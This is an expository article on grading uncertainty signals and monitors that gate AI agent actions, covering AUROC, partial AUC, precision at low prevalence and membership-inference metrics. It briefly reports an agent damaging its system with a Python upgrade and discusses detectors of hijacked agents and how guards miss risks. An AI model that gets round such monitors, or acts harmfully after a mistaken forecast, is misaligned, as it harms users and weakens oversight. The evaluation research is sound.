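# Detection rates at low false-alarm budgets and partial AUROC for uncertainty signals that gate agent actions

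## Scores, thresholds and why AUROC averages over rates nobody would use

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks by running commands, editing files, clicking buttons or sending messages. Some of these actions do damage that is hard to undo. One safeguard is a gate, a rule that holds an action back when its uncertainty signal is high. The signal is a number that measures how unsure the agent is about what the action will do. Researchers mostly grade such signals by AUROC, which averages performance over every possible false-alarm rate. But a working gate operates at one rate, usually a low one, and a signal with a high AUROC can be nearly useless at that rate. Some evaluators therefore report other measures, such as the share of bad actions caught at a fixed false-alarm rate.

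### The agent, the signal and the gate

An agent has to predict an outcome before it can be unsure about it, and the component that makes the prediction is called a world model. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) defines a language world model as a text generator that takes the interaction history and the current action and produces the agent's next observation. For example, if the action is to run a Python script that needs too much memory, the model has to reason through array sizes and memory to predict the out-of-memory error. If the action is a tap on a phone, it has to produce the next screen.

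*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) builds a guard for computer-using agents on predictions of this kind. Its motivating example is an agent that changes the Python version in the base environment to get a project's code running. This seemingly harmless upgrade fixes the immediate problem but breaks the package managers and services that depend on the old version, and recovery can mean reinstalling the system. SafePred uses a language model to predict the short-term and long-term consequences of each candidate action. It then compares these predictions with written safety policies, turns any violations into a risk score, and allows only candidates that score at or below a threshold. If none qualifies, the agent receives the predicted risks as feedback and proposes something else.

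Such a guard depends on accurate predictions. If the world model wrongly predicts that an upgrade will be harmless, the risk score is low and the action goes ahead. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven prediction models on recorded agent runs and found that a model could have fairly high overall accuracy and still miss many risks, especially several steps ahead. Most steps in a run are harmless, so a model can reach high accuracy by getting only those right. In one trace, the agent acted immediately after a zero-risk forecast, with no further check.

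An uncertainty signal addresses this gap because it concerns how far to trust the prediction, rather than how bad the predicted outcome is. The gate can be very simple. In *ReDAct* (2026), a small language model proposes an action, and a larger, more expensive model decides instead if the small model's uncertainty score for the proposal is above a threshold. ReDAct's score concerns the choice of action and not its consequences, but the gate works the same way. Other gates pause the action and ask a person, or block it.

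Grading an uncertainty signal requires deciding which actions it should flag. The bad cases here are harmful mispredictions, which are actions that the agent expected to be harmless but that did harm. The harmless cases are actions that did no harm. Actions that the agent expects to be harmful are left out of the count, since the prediction is already enough to stop them. A harmless case can still surprise the agent, as when a file opens in a different program from the one it expected. A high uncertainty score was justified in a sense, but the pause took somebody's time and prevented no harm, so it counts as a false alarm.

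### From a threshold to a curve

A gate raises an alarm when a score is above a threshold. The detection rate, also called the true-positive rate (TPR) or recall, is the share of bad cases that raise an alarm. The false-alarm rate, or false-positive rate (FPR), is the share of harmless cases that do. Each threshold gives one pair of these rates, called its operating point. Lowering the threshold can only add alarms, so each rate rises or stays the same.

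The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate for all thresholds. *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic* (Hanley and McNeil, 1982) gives an example in which a single reader rated CT scans of 109 patients with neurological problems, 51 of them abnormal and 58 normal, on a five-step scale from "definitely normal" to "definitely abnormal". If only the top rating counts as an alarm, the reader catches 33 of the 51 abnormal scans and wrongly flags 2 of the 58 normal ones, a detection rate of 65% at a false-alarm rate of 3.4%. If "probably abnormal" counts as well, the reader catches 44 and wrongly flags 13, or 86% at 22%. Adding "questionable" gives 90% at 33%, and adding "probably normal" gives 94% at 43%. The lowest threshold flags every scan, so both rates are 100%. The ROC curve joins these points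 with straight lines, starting from the point where no scan is flagged and both rates are zero.

AUROC is the area under that curve, here 0.893. An uninformative signal has an expected AUROC of 0.5, and a signal that scores every bad case above every harmless one has an AUROC of 1.

### Two readings of the area

Hanley and McNeil's paper is best known for explaining what the area means. Take one abnormal and one normal scan at random: AUROC is the probability that the abnormal one has the higher rating, with a tie counting as half. The 51 abnormal and 58 normal scans form 2,958 pairs, the reader's ratings score 2,642 points on them, and 2,642 divided by 2,958 is 0.893. In the notation of Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, where $S^+$ is the score of a random bad case and $S^-$ that of a random harmless one,

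$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(S^+ > S^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(S^+ = S^-).$$

The other reading follows from the definition of an area. *Is AUC the best measure for practical comparison of anomaly detectors?* (2023) writes it as

$$\text{AUROC} = \int_0^1 \text{TPR}(\text{FPR})\; d\,\text{FPR},$$

which is the average detection rate over all false-alarm rates from 0 to 1. To see why the two readings agree, pick a harmless case at random and put the threshold at its score. The detection rate at that threshold is the share of bad cases that outscore it. Averaged over all harmless cases, this is the chance that a random bad case outscores a random harmless one. And because the harmless case is equally likely to sit anywhere in the ranking of harmless cases, the thresholds picked this way spread evenly over the false-alarm rates.

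AUROC weights all false-alarm rates equally, which is a problem for a gate. The range from 0 to 1% counts as much as the range from 63% to 64%, where the gate would stop almost two thirds of all harmless actions. Because the detection rate cannot exceed 1, false-alarm rates up to 1% contribute at most 0.01 to the area under the curve.

Detection at low false-alarm rates also affects AUROC indirectly, because an ROC curve never falls. A signal that catches 60% of bad cases at a 1% false-alarm rate catches at least 60% at every higher rate, so its AUROC is at least 0.594. But a high AUROC guarantees little about detection at low false-alarm rates. For example, a signal that catches no bad cases up to a false-alarm rate of 1% and all of them above it has an AUROC of 0.99.

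### Two signals and a budget of 1%

Most of the ROC curve covers false-alarm rates that are too high for most deployments. Every false alarm stops an action that should have gone ahead, and often takes up a person's attention. A deployment's false-alarm budget is the highest false-alarm rate, or the highest number of false alarms per day or week, that it can tolerate. How large the budget should be depends on how much harm each stop does. Gao points out that an operator deploys a score and a threshold, not an AUROC, and describes the operator's problem as choosing the threshold that maximizes the detection rate while keeping the false-alarm rate within the budget.

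Consider two invented signals, A and B, whose ROC curves are straight lines between a few points. Signal A's curve runs from (0, 0) through (0.01, 0.60) to (1, 1), with the false-alarm rate given first. Signal B's runs from (0, 0) through (0.01, 0.05) and (0.20, 0.95) to (1, 1). The area under each is a triangle plus one or more trapezoids:

- A: 0.003 + 0.792 = 0.795
- B: 0.00025 + 0.095 + 0.780 = 0.875

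B is clearly the better signal by AUROC. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 20 are harmful mispredictions and 9,980 are harmless. A budget of 1% allows about 100 false alarms. A catches 12 of the 20 harmful mispredictions within that budget, and B catches 1.

The table gives the expected catches at larger budgets as well.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Caught by A (of 20) | Caught by B (of 20) |
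|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 12.0 | 1.0 |
| 5% | 499 | 12.3 | 4.8 |
| 10% | 998 | 12.7 | 9.5 |
| 20% | 1,996 | 13.5 | 19.0 |
| 50% | 4,990 | 16.0 | 19.4 |

The curves cross at a false-alarm rate of about 13.7%. B is better only for an operator who can tolerate about 1,370 needless stops in 10,000 actions.

A third way of writing the area explains how signal B can do so much worse than A despite its higher AUROC. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows that AUROC equals 1 minus the average false-alarm rate that results from setting the threshold at the score of each bad case in turn. That rate is the share of harmless cases that score higher than the bad case. For 18 of B's 20 bad cases, it is between 1% and 20%, averaging about 10.5%. This is low enough to keep B's AUROC high, but all 18 cases fall outside the 1% budget. Signal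 A puts 12 bad cases in the top percentile, where the rate is close to zero, and scatters the other 8 over the rest of the ranking, where it averages about 50%. Those 8 pull down A's AUROC, but a gate with a 1% budget would miss them even if they ranked just outside the top percentile.

The example was constructed so that the curves cross, and those of two real signals need not cross this way, but crossing curves are a familiar problem. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) plots two curves with the same area. When the false-alarm rate has to stay under 10%, one reaches a detection rate of 80% and the other only 50%. In *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems*, Brabec and Machlica (2018) discuss network security, where harmless traffic often outnumbers attacks by more than 1,000 to 1 and each alarm is expensive to investigate. They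 put the usable region at false-alarm rates up to 0.01%, so 99.99% of the area under the curve belongs to thresholds at which nobody would run the system, and they treat that area as noise in the result. They also show two curves where the one with a 5% higher AUROC performs worse in the region of interest.

### Why most alarms are false when bad cases are rare

Signal A does well in the example, but only 12 of its 112 alarms within the 1% budget are genuine. Its precision, the fraction of alarms that point to a harmful misprediction, is therefore 11%. Signal B's precision is 1 in 101. Even a signal that caught all 20 harmful mispredictions at the same false-alarm rate would reach only 17%, because 1% of the other 9,980 cases is still about 100 false alarms. For half of signal A's alarms to be genuine, it would have to catch its 12 harmful mispredictions with only 12 false alarms, a false-alarm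 rate of about 0.12%.

Precision follows from the two rates and from the share of bad cases, or prevalence, $\pi$:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi\,\text{TPR}}{\pi\,\text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}}.$$

Prevalence appears in this formula but not in the detection rate or the false-alarm rate. The detection rate is calculated only from bad cases and the false-alarm rate only from harmless ones, so adding more cases of either kind from the same source does not change the ROC curve. Suppose the evaluators of signal A had built a test set of 10,000 actions, 2,000 of them harmful. At the same operating point, the unchanged signal would catch 1,200 of them with 80 false alarms, and its precision would be 94%. *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* (Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues, 2024) confirmed this by simulation, with 1,000 repetitions at ratios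 of bad to harmless cases of 1:1, 1:9 and 1:99. For a classifier of given skill, the AUROC was the same at all three ratios. Precision at the same point on the curve could be 0.87 in one dataset and 0.39 in another.

Accuracy, the share of all cases that the gate classifies correctly, is even less useful when bad cases are rare. In the example, a gate that never raises an alarm classifies 9,980 of the 10,000 actions correctly, an accuracy of 99.8%.

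*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) studies detectors that read the record of an agent's tool calls for signs that an attacker has redirected it. The same arithmetic applies to uncertainty signals. One detector has a measured AUROC of 0.879, almost the same as signal B's. At a threshold fixed on the training data, it catches 77% of attacked runs and flags 19% of the others. If 2% of runs are under attack, its precision is 0.076, or 12.2 false alerts for every true one. At a prevalence of 0.1%, its precision would be 0.004. In the eleven published evaluations that the researchers audited, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples, so a precision figure from one of them would greatly overstate precision where attacks are rare.

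The ROC curve depends on which harmless cases are tested, though not on how many. In the same work, the detector just described flags 12% of ordinary benign runs and 39% of the benchmark's "hard negatives", a separate class of harmless runs that are more difficult to tell from attacks. At a 2% attack rate, its precision would be 0.117 if all the harmless cases were ordinary runs and 0.039 if they were all hard negatives. Similarly, an agent's uncertainty signal would have a lower false-alarm rate on a test set full of routine file reads than over a week of unfamiliar software.

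### What AUROC is good for

AUROC became the standard for good reasons. It needs no threshold, so researchers can compare two signals before anyone knows where and how a gate will run. McDermott and colleagues, who make the most careful case for it, prove that when a model ranks two neighbouring cases the wrong way round, correcting their order raises AUROC by the same amount wherever they sit in the ranking. The example of the 10,000 actions has 199,600 pairs of a harmful and a harmless action, so each correction raises AUROC by 1/199,600. Without a deployment in view, there is no reason to value one correction over another, so a measure that weights them equally is the fair choice.

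The AUROC also makes full use of scarce data, because every bad case and every harmless case enters the pairwise count. The detection rate at a single threshold depends only on how many bad cases fall on either side of it. For the 109 CT scans, Hanley and McNeil put the standard error of the AUROC at 0.032. The detection rate at the strictest threshold, 33 out of 51, has a standard error of about 0.067 by the usual formula for a proportion, twice as large. With only 20 bad cases, as in the example above, signal A's detection rate of 0.60 would have a standard error of 0.11. Evaluators with a few dozen harmful mispredictions may well be able to rank two signals by AUROC but not by their detection rates at a 1% false-alarm rate.

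McDermott and colleagues also recommend AUROC where a miss does much more harm than a false alarm, as in early screening for cancer. The same reasoning surely applies to some agents, since a single wiped disk outweighs a great many needless pauses. An operator who would accept a pause at every fifth harmless action should prefer signal B, which then catches 19 of the 20. But this reasoning holds only where users can tolerate the pauses. An agent that needs a person's approval that often saves much less work than its users hoped, and people who approve hundreds of harmless actions in a row may stop reading them.

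When false alarms are the worse mistake, McDermott and colleagues say that AUROC can obscure the improvements that matter most, which are among the highest scores. For some such uses they recommend the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against detection rate and gives more weight to the top of the ranking. Like all measures built on precision, it changes with the share of bad cases in the test set. A partial AUC avoids this problem. Richardson and colleagues simulated two classifiers, one better at low false-alarm rates and the other at high ones, which the full AUROC did not distinguish. The area up to a false-alarm rate of 10% separated them clearly, and it stayed the same however rare the bad cases were.

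## Medical tests and the invention of partial AUC

Partial AUC comes from the evaluation of medical tests. Screening programmes test people who feel well, and almost all of them are free of the disease, so even a modest false-alarm rate sends many healthy people for further scans or biopsies. In a town of 50,000, a test that wrongly flags 10% of healthy people would send about 5,000 of them for follow-up. Dodd and Pepe argue in *Partial AUC Estimation and Regression* (2003) that the left end of the ROC curve, where false alarms are few, is the part that matters for screening.

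### From a point on the curve to a slice of it

The simplest remedy is to report the detection rate at one fixed false-alarm rate. McNeil and Hanley (1984) discussed this measure in detail and showed how to calculate confidence limits for it. But the developers of a new test often do not know which threshold clinics will use, and the threshold may vary between clinics. McClish (1989), in *Analyzing a Portion of the ROC Curve*, proposed measuring the area under part of the curve and derived the variance needed to compare two such areas. The paper's worked example compares readings of head CT scans with and without the patient's clinical history, over a range of false-alarm rates chosen in advance.

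For a range that runs from 0 to an upper limit $b$, the partial AUC is

$$\text{pAUC}(b) = \int_0^b \text{TPR}(\text{FPR})\; d\,\text{FPR}.$$

A perfect test detects every case at every false-alarm rate, so its pAUC is $b$. The ROC curve of a useless test is the diagonal, and the area under it up to $b$ is $b^2/2$. With $b = 1$, the pAUC is the ordinary AUROC.

*Determining a Range of False-positive Rates for Which ROC Curves Differ* (McClish, 1990) gives a method for finding the false-alarm rates at which two tests have different detection rates. The method is useful for describing two tests but is a bad way to choose $b$, because an evaluator who looks at the curves first can pick a range in which the test they favour does better.

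The right-hand end of the curve matters more for tests that must miss very few patients. For such tests, Jiang, Metz and Nishikawa (1996), in *A Receiver Operating Characteristic Partial Area Index for Highly Sensitive Diagnostic Tests*, developed an index that covers only the part of the curve above a chosen detection rate. Their example compares a computer program with radiologists at telling malignant from benign findings on mammograms. According to *A new concordant partial AUC and partial c statistic for imbalanced data*, they set the minimum detection rate at 90% because finding a cancer matters more than avoiding an unnecessary biopsy. The computer did significantly better than the radiologists on the partial index (p = 0.03) but not on the full area (p = 0.21). The equivalent question for a gate is how many harmless actions it must stop to catch 90% of the harmful ones.

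### Ranking against the top harmless cases

AUROC is the probability that a random bad case outscores a random harmless one. Dodd and Pepe showed that pAUC has a similar interpretation, except that only the highest-scoring harmless cases count. If $q_b$ is the score that a share $b$ of harmless cases exceed, then

$$\text{pAUC}(b) = \Pr(S^+ > S^-,\; S^- > q_b) = b \cdot \Pr(S^+ > S^- \mid S^- > q_b).$$

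These top harmless cases would cause the false alarms at a threshold within the range. How the test orders the harmless cases further down the ranking does not affect pAUC.

The estimator is a count over pairs. With $n_+$ bad cases and $n_-$ harmless ones,

$$\widehat{\text{pAUC}}(b) = \frac{1}{n_+ n_-} \sum_{i=1}^{n_+} \;\sum_{j \,\in\, \text{top } b} \mathbf{1}[s_i^+ > s_j^-],$$

where the inner sum runs over the $b\,n_-$ harmless cases with the highest scores. If $b\,n_-$ is not a whole number, the evaluator interpolates. Take the invented signals A and B, with their 20 harmful mispredictions and 9,980 harmless actions. At $b$ = 1%, about 100 harmless actions count, which makes 2,000 pairs. Signal A puts the harmful action higher in about 600 of them and signal B in about 50. Dividing by all 199,600 pairs gives a pAUC of 0.003 for A and 0.00025 for B.

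Earlier methods fitted a smooth curve to the data and calculated the area under it, usually assuming that the scores of diseased and healthy people each follow a normal distribution, at least after some rescaling. Dodd and Pepe compared these methods with counting pairs on a simulated disease in which 30% of patients had greatly raised values and the other 70% looked just like healthy people. The true pAUC up to a false-alarm rate of 5% was 0.0158. Counting pairs gave 0.0160 on average, while the method that assumed normal distributions gave 0.023 and one of the more flexible curve-fitting methods gave 0.003. All the methods came within 9% of the true value for the full area. Signal A has much the same shape as the simulated disease, with most of its bad cases at the very top and the rest scattered, so fitting a smooth curve would probably give a wrong pAUC for the same reason.

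Dodd and Pepe then compared two ways of detecting prostate cancer from prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein in the blood: the total amount of PSA and the ratio of free PSA to the total. The blood samples came from an earlier trial of dietary supplements and included 240 men who were diagnosed with prostate cancer within eight years and 237 men of similar age who were not. Published false-alarm rates for the standard PSA threshold ran from 10% to 70%, so Dodd and Pepe took the midpoint, 40%, as $b$. For blood drawn at the time of diagnosis, their fitted model implies an average detection rate over false-alarm rates up to $b$ of 88% for total PSA and 73% for the ratio. They report the difference in terms of odds, the number of correctly ordered pairs for each incorrectly ordered one. The odds were 2.67 times as high for total PSA, but the difference was not quite statistically significant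 (p = 0.07). For blood drawn four years before diagnosis, the odds were only 1.4 times as high.

Dodd and Pepe argue for low false-alarm rates, so it is odd that they settle on a limit of 40%. They mention that others had advocated limits as low as 5% for cancer screening, and they concede that the choice of range "may be arguable".

### Two scales for the same number

Raw pAUC values are awkward to read because they can never exceed $b$. One solution is to divide by $b$, which gives the average detection rate over the range. The other, which MedCalc, a statistics program, attributes to McClish's 1989 paper, stretches the values so that a useless test scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1, as with the full AUROC:

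$$\text{pAUC}_s = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\text{pAUC} - b^2/2}{b - b^2/2}\right).$$

At $b$ = 0.01, the two scales give very different numbers for the same signals.

| | Raw pAUC | Divided by $b$ | Rescaled to 0.5–1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useless signal | 0.00005 | 0.005 | 0.500 |
| Signal B | 0.00025 | 0.025 | 0.510 |
| Signal A | 0.00300 | 0.300 | 0.648 |
| Perfect signal | 0.01000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

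Signal A's unrescaled score of 0.300 is 60 times that of a useless signal, but a reader who expects the rescaled version will think it is worse than chance. Signal A catches 60% of harmful mispredictions at a 1% false-alarm rate, even though its rescaled score of 0.648 looks like a mediocre AUROC.

Papers and software differ in which version they report, and many call it "pAUC" without saying which. MedCalc gives the rescaled value and tests it against 0.5. *omicsNPC*, a paper on statistical methods for biological data, also uses the rescaled value, over false-alarm rates up to 10%. *Partial AUC Maximization via Nonlinear Scoring Functions* (Ueda and Fujino, 2018) defines pAUC as the area divided by the width of the range. Dodd and Pepe report the raw area. A published pAUC is hard to interpret without both its scale and its $b$. Dividing by $b$ does not make different ranges comparable,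 because a useless signal then scores $b/2$, which is 0.005 at a limit of 1% and 0.05 at a limit of 10%.

### Setting a minimum detection rate as well

A test can have the better pAUC and still miss too many patients at every threshold in the range. Yang, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *Two-Way Partial AUC and Its Properties*, therefore limit both rates. Their two-way pAUC is the area under the curve that lies to the left of a maximum false-alarm rate $b$ and above a minimum detection rate $a$:

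$$\text{pAUC}(a, b) = \int_{u_a}^{b} \big(\text{TPR}(u) - a\big)\, du,$$

where $u_a$ is the false-alarm rate at which the curve reaches $a$. If the curve does not reach $a$ before $b$, the two-way pAUC is zero. In terms of pairs, it leaves out the easiest bad cases, the share $a$ with the highest scores, and compares the remaining ones with the top-scoring harmless cases.

Yang and colleagues compare two markers, Concavity SE and Worst Smoothness, on breast-cancer data from 189 patients with malignant tumours and 280 with benign ones. They require a detection rate of at least 50% and a false-alarm rate of at most 35%. The two-way pAUC is higher for Concavity SE (0.0311 versus 0.0278), but the ordinary pAUC is higher for Worst Smoothness (0.1253 versus 0.1101). They conclude that using the ordinary version can lead to choosing the wrong marker.

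But the ordinary areas cover different ranges. Each starts at the false-alarm rate where that marker's detection rate reaches 50%, which is 19% for Concavity SE and 15.2% for Worst Smoothness. Worst Smoothness has the larger area partly because its range is wider. Dividing each area by the width of its range removes the disagreement, giving an average detection rate of about 69% for Concavity SE and 63% for Worst Smoothness.

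Wechsung and Konietschke (2021), in *Simultaneous inference for partial areas under receiver operating curves*, make a better case for the two-way version. They find it strange to require a minimum false-alarm rate, as an ordinary pAUC does when its range starts above zero. That limit serves only to guarantee a minimum detection rate, and that minimum differs between markers, so it is more natural to set the minimum detection rate directly.

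For a gate with a tight false-alarm budget, the two-way pAUC can score many signals zero and so fail to rank them, because any signal that doesn't reach the minimum detection rate scores zero. Signal B, for example, never catches more than 5% of harmful mispredictions within a 1% false-alarm rate, so it scores zero with any minimum above 5%. Small regions also weaken statistical tests. Yang and colleagues simulated two identical markers with a minimum detection rate of 70% and a maximum false-alarm rate of 40%. A test that should have found a false difference 5% of the time found one only about 1% of the time, and a test that conservative will also miss many real differences. Yang and colleagues advise a compromise between the limits that clinicians want and a region large enough to contain useful data.

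### What partial AUC costs

The choice of $b$ can determine which signal scores higher. A has the higher pAUC for every limit up to about 31%, and B has the higher pAUC for every limit above that. This is a good reason to fix $b$ before seeing any results, and to base it on how many false alarms the deployment can tolerate.

pAUC also has a milder version of AUROC's original problem, because it still averages over false-alarm rates within its range. With $b$ set to 20%, the average detection rate is 62% for A and 48% for B, so pAUC favours A, although B is much the better signal for a gate that actually runs at 20%. If the operator knows the false-alarm rate at which the gate will run, the detection rate at that point is the more relevant number. pAUC makes more sense when the operator knows only an upper limit, or when several deployments with different budgets will share the same signal.

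Sampling error is the other main drawback. In one of Dodd and Pepe's simulations, with 50 diseased and 50 healthy subjects, the pAUC up to 10% was 0.042 and its standard error was about 0.010, almost a quarter of the value. (Their table labels the standard errors as multiplied by 100, but their size is plausible for such small samples only if the factor is 10.) The full AUROC of the same test, 0.83, would have a standard error of about 0.04 by Hanley and McNeil's formula, or 5% of its value. The pAUC is noisier because it depends heavily on the scores of only five healthy subjects, the top 10% of the 50.

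*The clinical meaning of the area under a receiver operating characteristic curve* warns that comparisons of pAUC may lack the statistical power to detect real differences. Their power depends on where the two curves differ. Yang and colleagues simulated a pair in which one curve was higher everywhere. With 30 subjects in each group, a test on the full AUROC detected the difference in 33% of runs, and a test on an ordinary pAUC over a shared range detected it in 28% or 32%, depending on the range. When the difference is concentrated in one part of the curve, as with the mammograms, a test on the partial area can detect a difference that a test on the full area misses. Wechsung and Konietschke found that tests on the two-way area often had more power than tests on the full area.

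Some statisticians still prefer the full area. Walter (2005), in *The partial area under the summary ROC curve*, studied ROC curves that pool the results of many studies of the same test. Walter found the partial area rather sensitive to differences between the studies, whereas earlier work had found the full area robust, and on balance recommends the full area.

### Does AUROC treat all classifiers alike?

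Researchers also dispute whether AUROC is a fair way to compare classifiers, even when the whole curve matters. Hand (2009) argued in *Measuring classifier performance* that AUROC weighs misses against false alarms differently for each classifier, and that this is a more serious defect than its behaviour when curves cross.

The argument starts from costs. Suppose that a false alarm costs $c$ and a miss costs $1 - c$, so that at $c$ = 0.01 a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. For each value of $c$, a classifier has a best threshold, and that threshold gives it a lowest achievable average loss, $R^*(c)$. A sensible overall measure would average this loss over the values of $c$ that might apply. Hand showed that AUROC amounts to such an average. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, write it as

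$$\text{AUROC} = 1 - \frac{1}{2\pi(1-\pi)}\,\mathbb{E}\big[R^*(s)\big],$$

where $\pi$ is the share of bad cases and $s$ is the score of a random case. The formula applies to calibrated scores, which means that 20% of the cases with a score of 0.2 are bad, and so on. The trouble is that the costs in the average are the classifier's own scores.

For example, suppose 10% of patients have a disease. One test gives everybody a probability close to 10%. The other gives about nine in ten patients a probability of 1% and the rest 90%. AUROC evaluates the first test as if a miss were about nine times as bad as a false alarm, and the second mostly as if a miss were 99 times as bad. But the harm from a missed diagnosis depends on the disease and its treatment, not on which test the doctor used. Hand's alternative, the H measure, averages the loss over one distribution of costs that is the same for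 every classifier. *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (2012) adds that the objection holds on the condition that the decision about each case depends only on its own score and the threshold, not on the scores of other cases.

Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, replied that the incoherence comes from Hand's assumption that the operator always chooses the best threshold for the costs. They assume instead that the threshold is the score of a randomly chosen case, and that all values of $c$ are equally likely. The expected loss then depends on AUROC in the same way for every classifier. To see why, draw two cases at random, use the score of one as the threshold and classify the other. If both are bad or both are harmless, the chance of an error is one half. If one is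 bad and the other harmless, an error occurs only when the harmless one scores higher, which has probability 1 − AUROC. The expected error rate is therefore

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\pi^2 + (1-\pi)^2\big) + 2\pi(1-\pi)(1 - \text{AUROC}),$$

and nothing in it except AUROC depends on the classifier.

The reply successfully defends AUROC's coherence, but it does not help the operator of a gate. A threshold set at the score of a random case is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so half the time it would stop more than half of all actions. Flores and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion, recommending AUROC when a decision-maker can act on a fixed number of cases but does not yet know how many, as when allocating intensive-care beds. An operator with a false-alarm budget may not know the exact number either, but knows it is small.

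Hand's objection also applies to pAUC to some extent. At the 0.2% rate of harmful mispredictions in the example, lowering signal A's threshold within the 1% range is worthwhile if a miss is more than about 8 times as harmful as a false alarm. For signal B, a miss has to be about 100 times as harmful. Averaging both signals over the same false-alarm rates therefore implies a different ratio of miss harm to false-alarm harm for each. This matters less if the limit is how many interruptions people will tolerate, because the false-alarm rate should then be held fixed. Flores and colleagues object that partial areas lack a clear interpretation in terms of decisions, and propose averaging the loss over a plausible range of these harm ratios instead. But their method treats scores as probabilities, and many uncertainty signals are not probabilities of harm.

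### Training a score to do well at the low end

Developers can also train a score to maximize pAUC, as researchers have done with a probe that reads a language model's activations. Standard training minimizes cross-entropy, a loss that penalizes a model in each case for giving the correct answer a low probability. That loss includes every harmless case, even though the great majority rank too low to affect pAUC.

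Maximizing the pair count directly is difficult because a small change to the model usually leaves the order of every pair unchanged. The count then stays the same and gives the training algorithm no direction in which to improve. Developers therefore replace the count with a smooth penalty, such as $(1 - d)^2$, where $d$ is the bad case's score minus the harmless one's. Selecting the top harmless cases is harder, because membership in the top 1% depends on the scores, and training changes the scores at every step. Neural networks also learn from small batches. A batch with 100 harmless cases has only one case in its own top 1%, which is a poor substitute for the top 1% of the whole dataset.

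Gerke, Tyekucheva and colleagues (2016), in *Logistic push*, avoid the selection by using ordinary logistic regression with extra weight on the harmless cases. They choose the weight that gives the best pAUC on held-out data. In simulations with 50 diseased and 50 healthy subjects, the method's pAUC up to a 20% false-alarm rate averaged 0.124, compared with 0.118 for unweighted regression and 0.117 for a more complicated method designed for pAUC.

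Ueda and Fujino found that training with $b$ = 1% was not the best way to do well at a 1% false-alarm rate. They trained classifiers to pick out 487 real astronomical objects from 267,074 spurious detections in telescope images. The table gives the results for their neural network at a false-alarm rate of 1%, averaged over five random splits of the data.

| Training objective | pAUC up to 1%, divided by $b$ | Detection rate at 1% |
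|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 13.9% | 24.5% |
| pAUC, $b$ = 1% | 16.1% | 29.0% |
| pAUC, $b$ = 5% | 25.1% | 43.2% |
| pAUC, $b$ = 10% | 24.0% | 41.9% |
| Full AUROC | 23.0% | 41.9% |

They suggest that with $b$ = 1% the network overfits to the few harmless cases that remain in the count. The table shows that most of the improvement over cross-entropy came from training on any kind of ranking. The network trained for the full AUROC did about as well as the best pAUC versions, and the differences between them were smaller than the variation between splits.

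Later work tried to make the optimization faster and more accurate. *Closing the Approximation Gap of Partial AUC Optimization* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses the squared penalty to compare each case with a few running quantities, such as the average score of the bad cases, instead of with every case of the other kind. The work per step then grows with the number of cases, not the number of pairs. The method also replaces the sorting of harmless cases with a threshold that the algorithm learns along with the model. The resulting function has a sharp corner, which makes it awkward to optimize. An earlier version of the method smoothed the corner, so it optimized something slightly different from pAUC. The new version gives each harmless case its own adjustable weight between 0 and 1, which reproduces the smooth-penalty objective exactly but uses more memory.

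In a test with 2,100 dog images and 67,900 other images, the exact version's pAUC up to a false-alarm rate of 30%, divided by $b$, was 0.856. The smoothed version reached 0.827, the best competing method 0.819 and cross-entropy 0.802. On one of the other datasets, an older method beat the exact version.

Training for a low false-alarm limit still requires many harmless cases. Jiang, Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the gap between performance on training data and on new data. The part of the bound that comes from harmless cases is proportional to $1/(b\,n_-)$, where $b$ is the false-alarm limit and $n_-$ is the number of harmless cases. To keep that part the same, training for $b$ = 1% takes 100 times as many harmless cases as training for the full AUROC. Their main experiments use limits of 30% and 50%, so they don't show how well the exact method works at 1%, where Ueda and Fujino's network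 did badly.

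## Privacy attacks and the move to detection at 0.1% false alarms

A detection rate at one fixed false-alarm rate is simpler to report than a partial AUC. It has become a standard measure in research on membership inference, which means guessing whether a particular record was in a model's training data. *Membership Inference Attacks fueled by Few-Short Learning to detect privacy leakage* (Jiménez-López, Rodríguez-Barroso et al., 2025) illustrates the privacy risk with a model that judges the stage of a cancer from tissue samples. Anyone who learns that a woman's tissue was in the training data also learns that she has cancer.

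A membership inference attack scores each record and guesses that those above a threshold were in the training set. Its detection rate is the share of members it identifies, and a false alarm is a non-member it labels a member. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, argued that researchers had been wrong to evaluate these attacks by accuracy or AUROC. They recommended the detection rate at a very low false-alarm rate, such as 0.1% or 0.001%, because false alarms directly reduce an attack's usefulness. They preferred this to precision because precision depends on the share of members in the population, which is often unknown.

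### Two attacks with the same accuracy

The argument compares two hypothetical attacks. The selective attack correctly identifies whether each of a known 0.1% of people was in the training data, and guesses at random for everyone else. The uniform attack is right 50.05% of the time for any person. Both have the same overall accuracy, since 0.1% × 1 + 99.9% × 0.5 = 50.05%. But the uniform attack is useless in practice, while the selective attack exposes one person in a thousand.

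AUROC hardly separates them either. Suppose the selective attack gives the highest scores to the people it knows are members, the lowest to those it knows are not, and random scores to the rest. Its ROC curve starts at a detection rate of 0.1% with no false alarms and then runs just above the diagonal, so its AUROC is 0.501. The uniform attack, if it only answers yes or no, has an AUROC of 0.5005. (Carlini and colleagues put the selective attack's AUROC at about 51%, which is too high by this arithmetic.)

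The table shows how many members each attack would find among a million members and a million non-members.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Selective attack finds | Uniform attack finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 10 | 1,010 | 10 |
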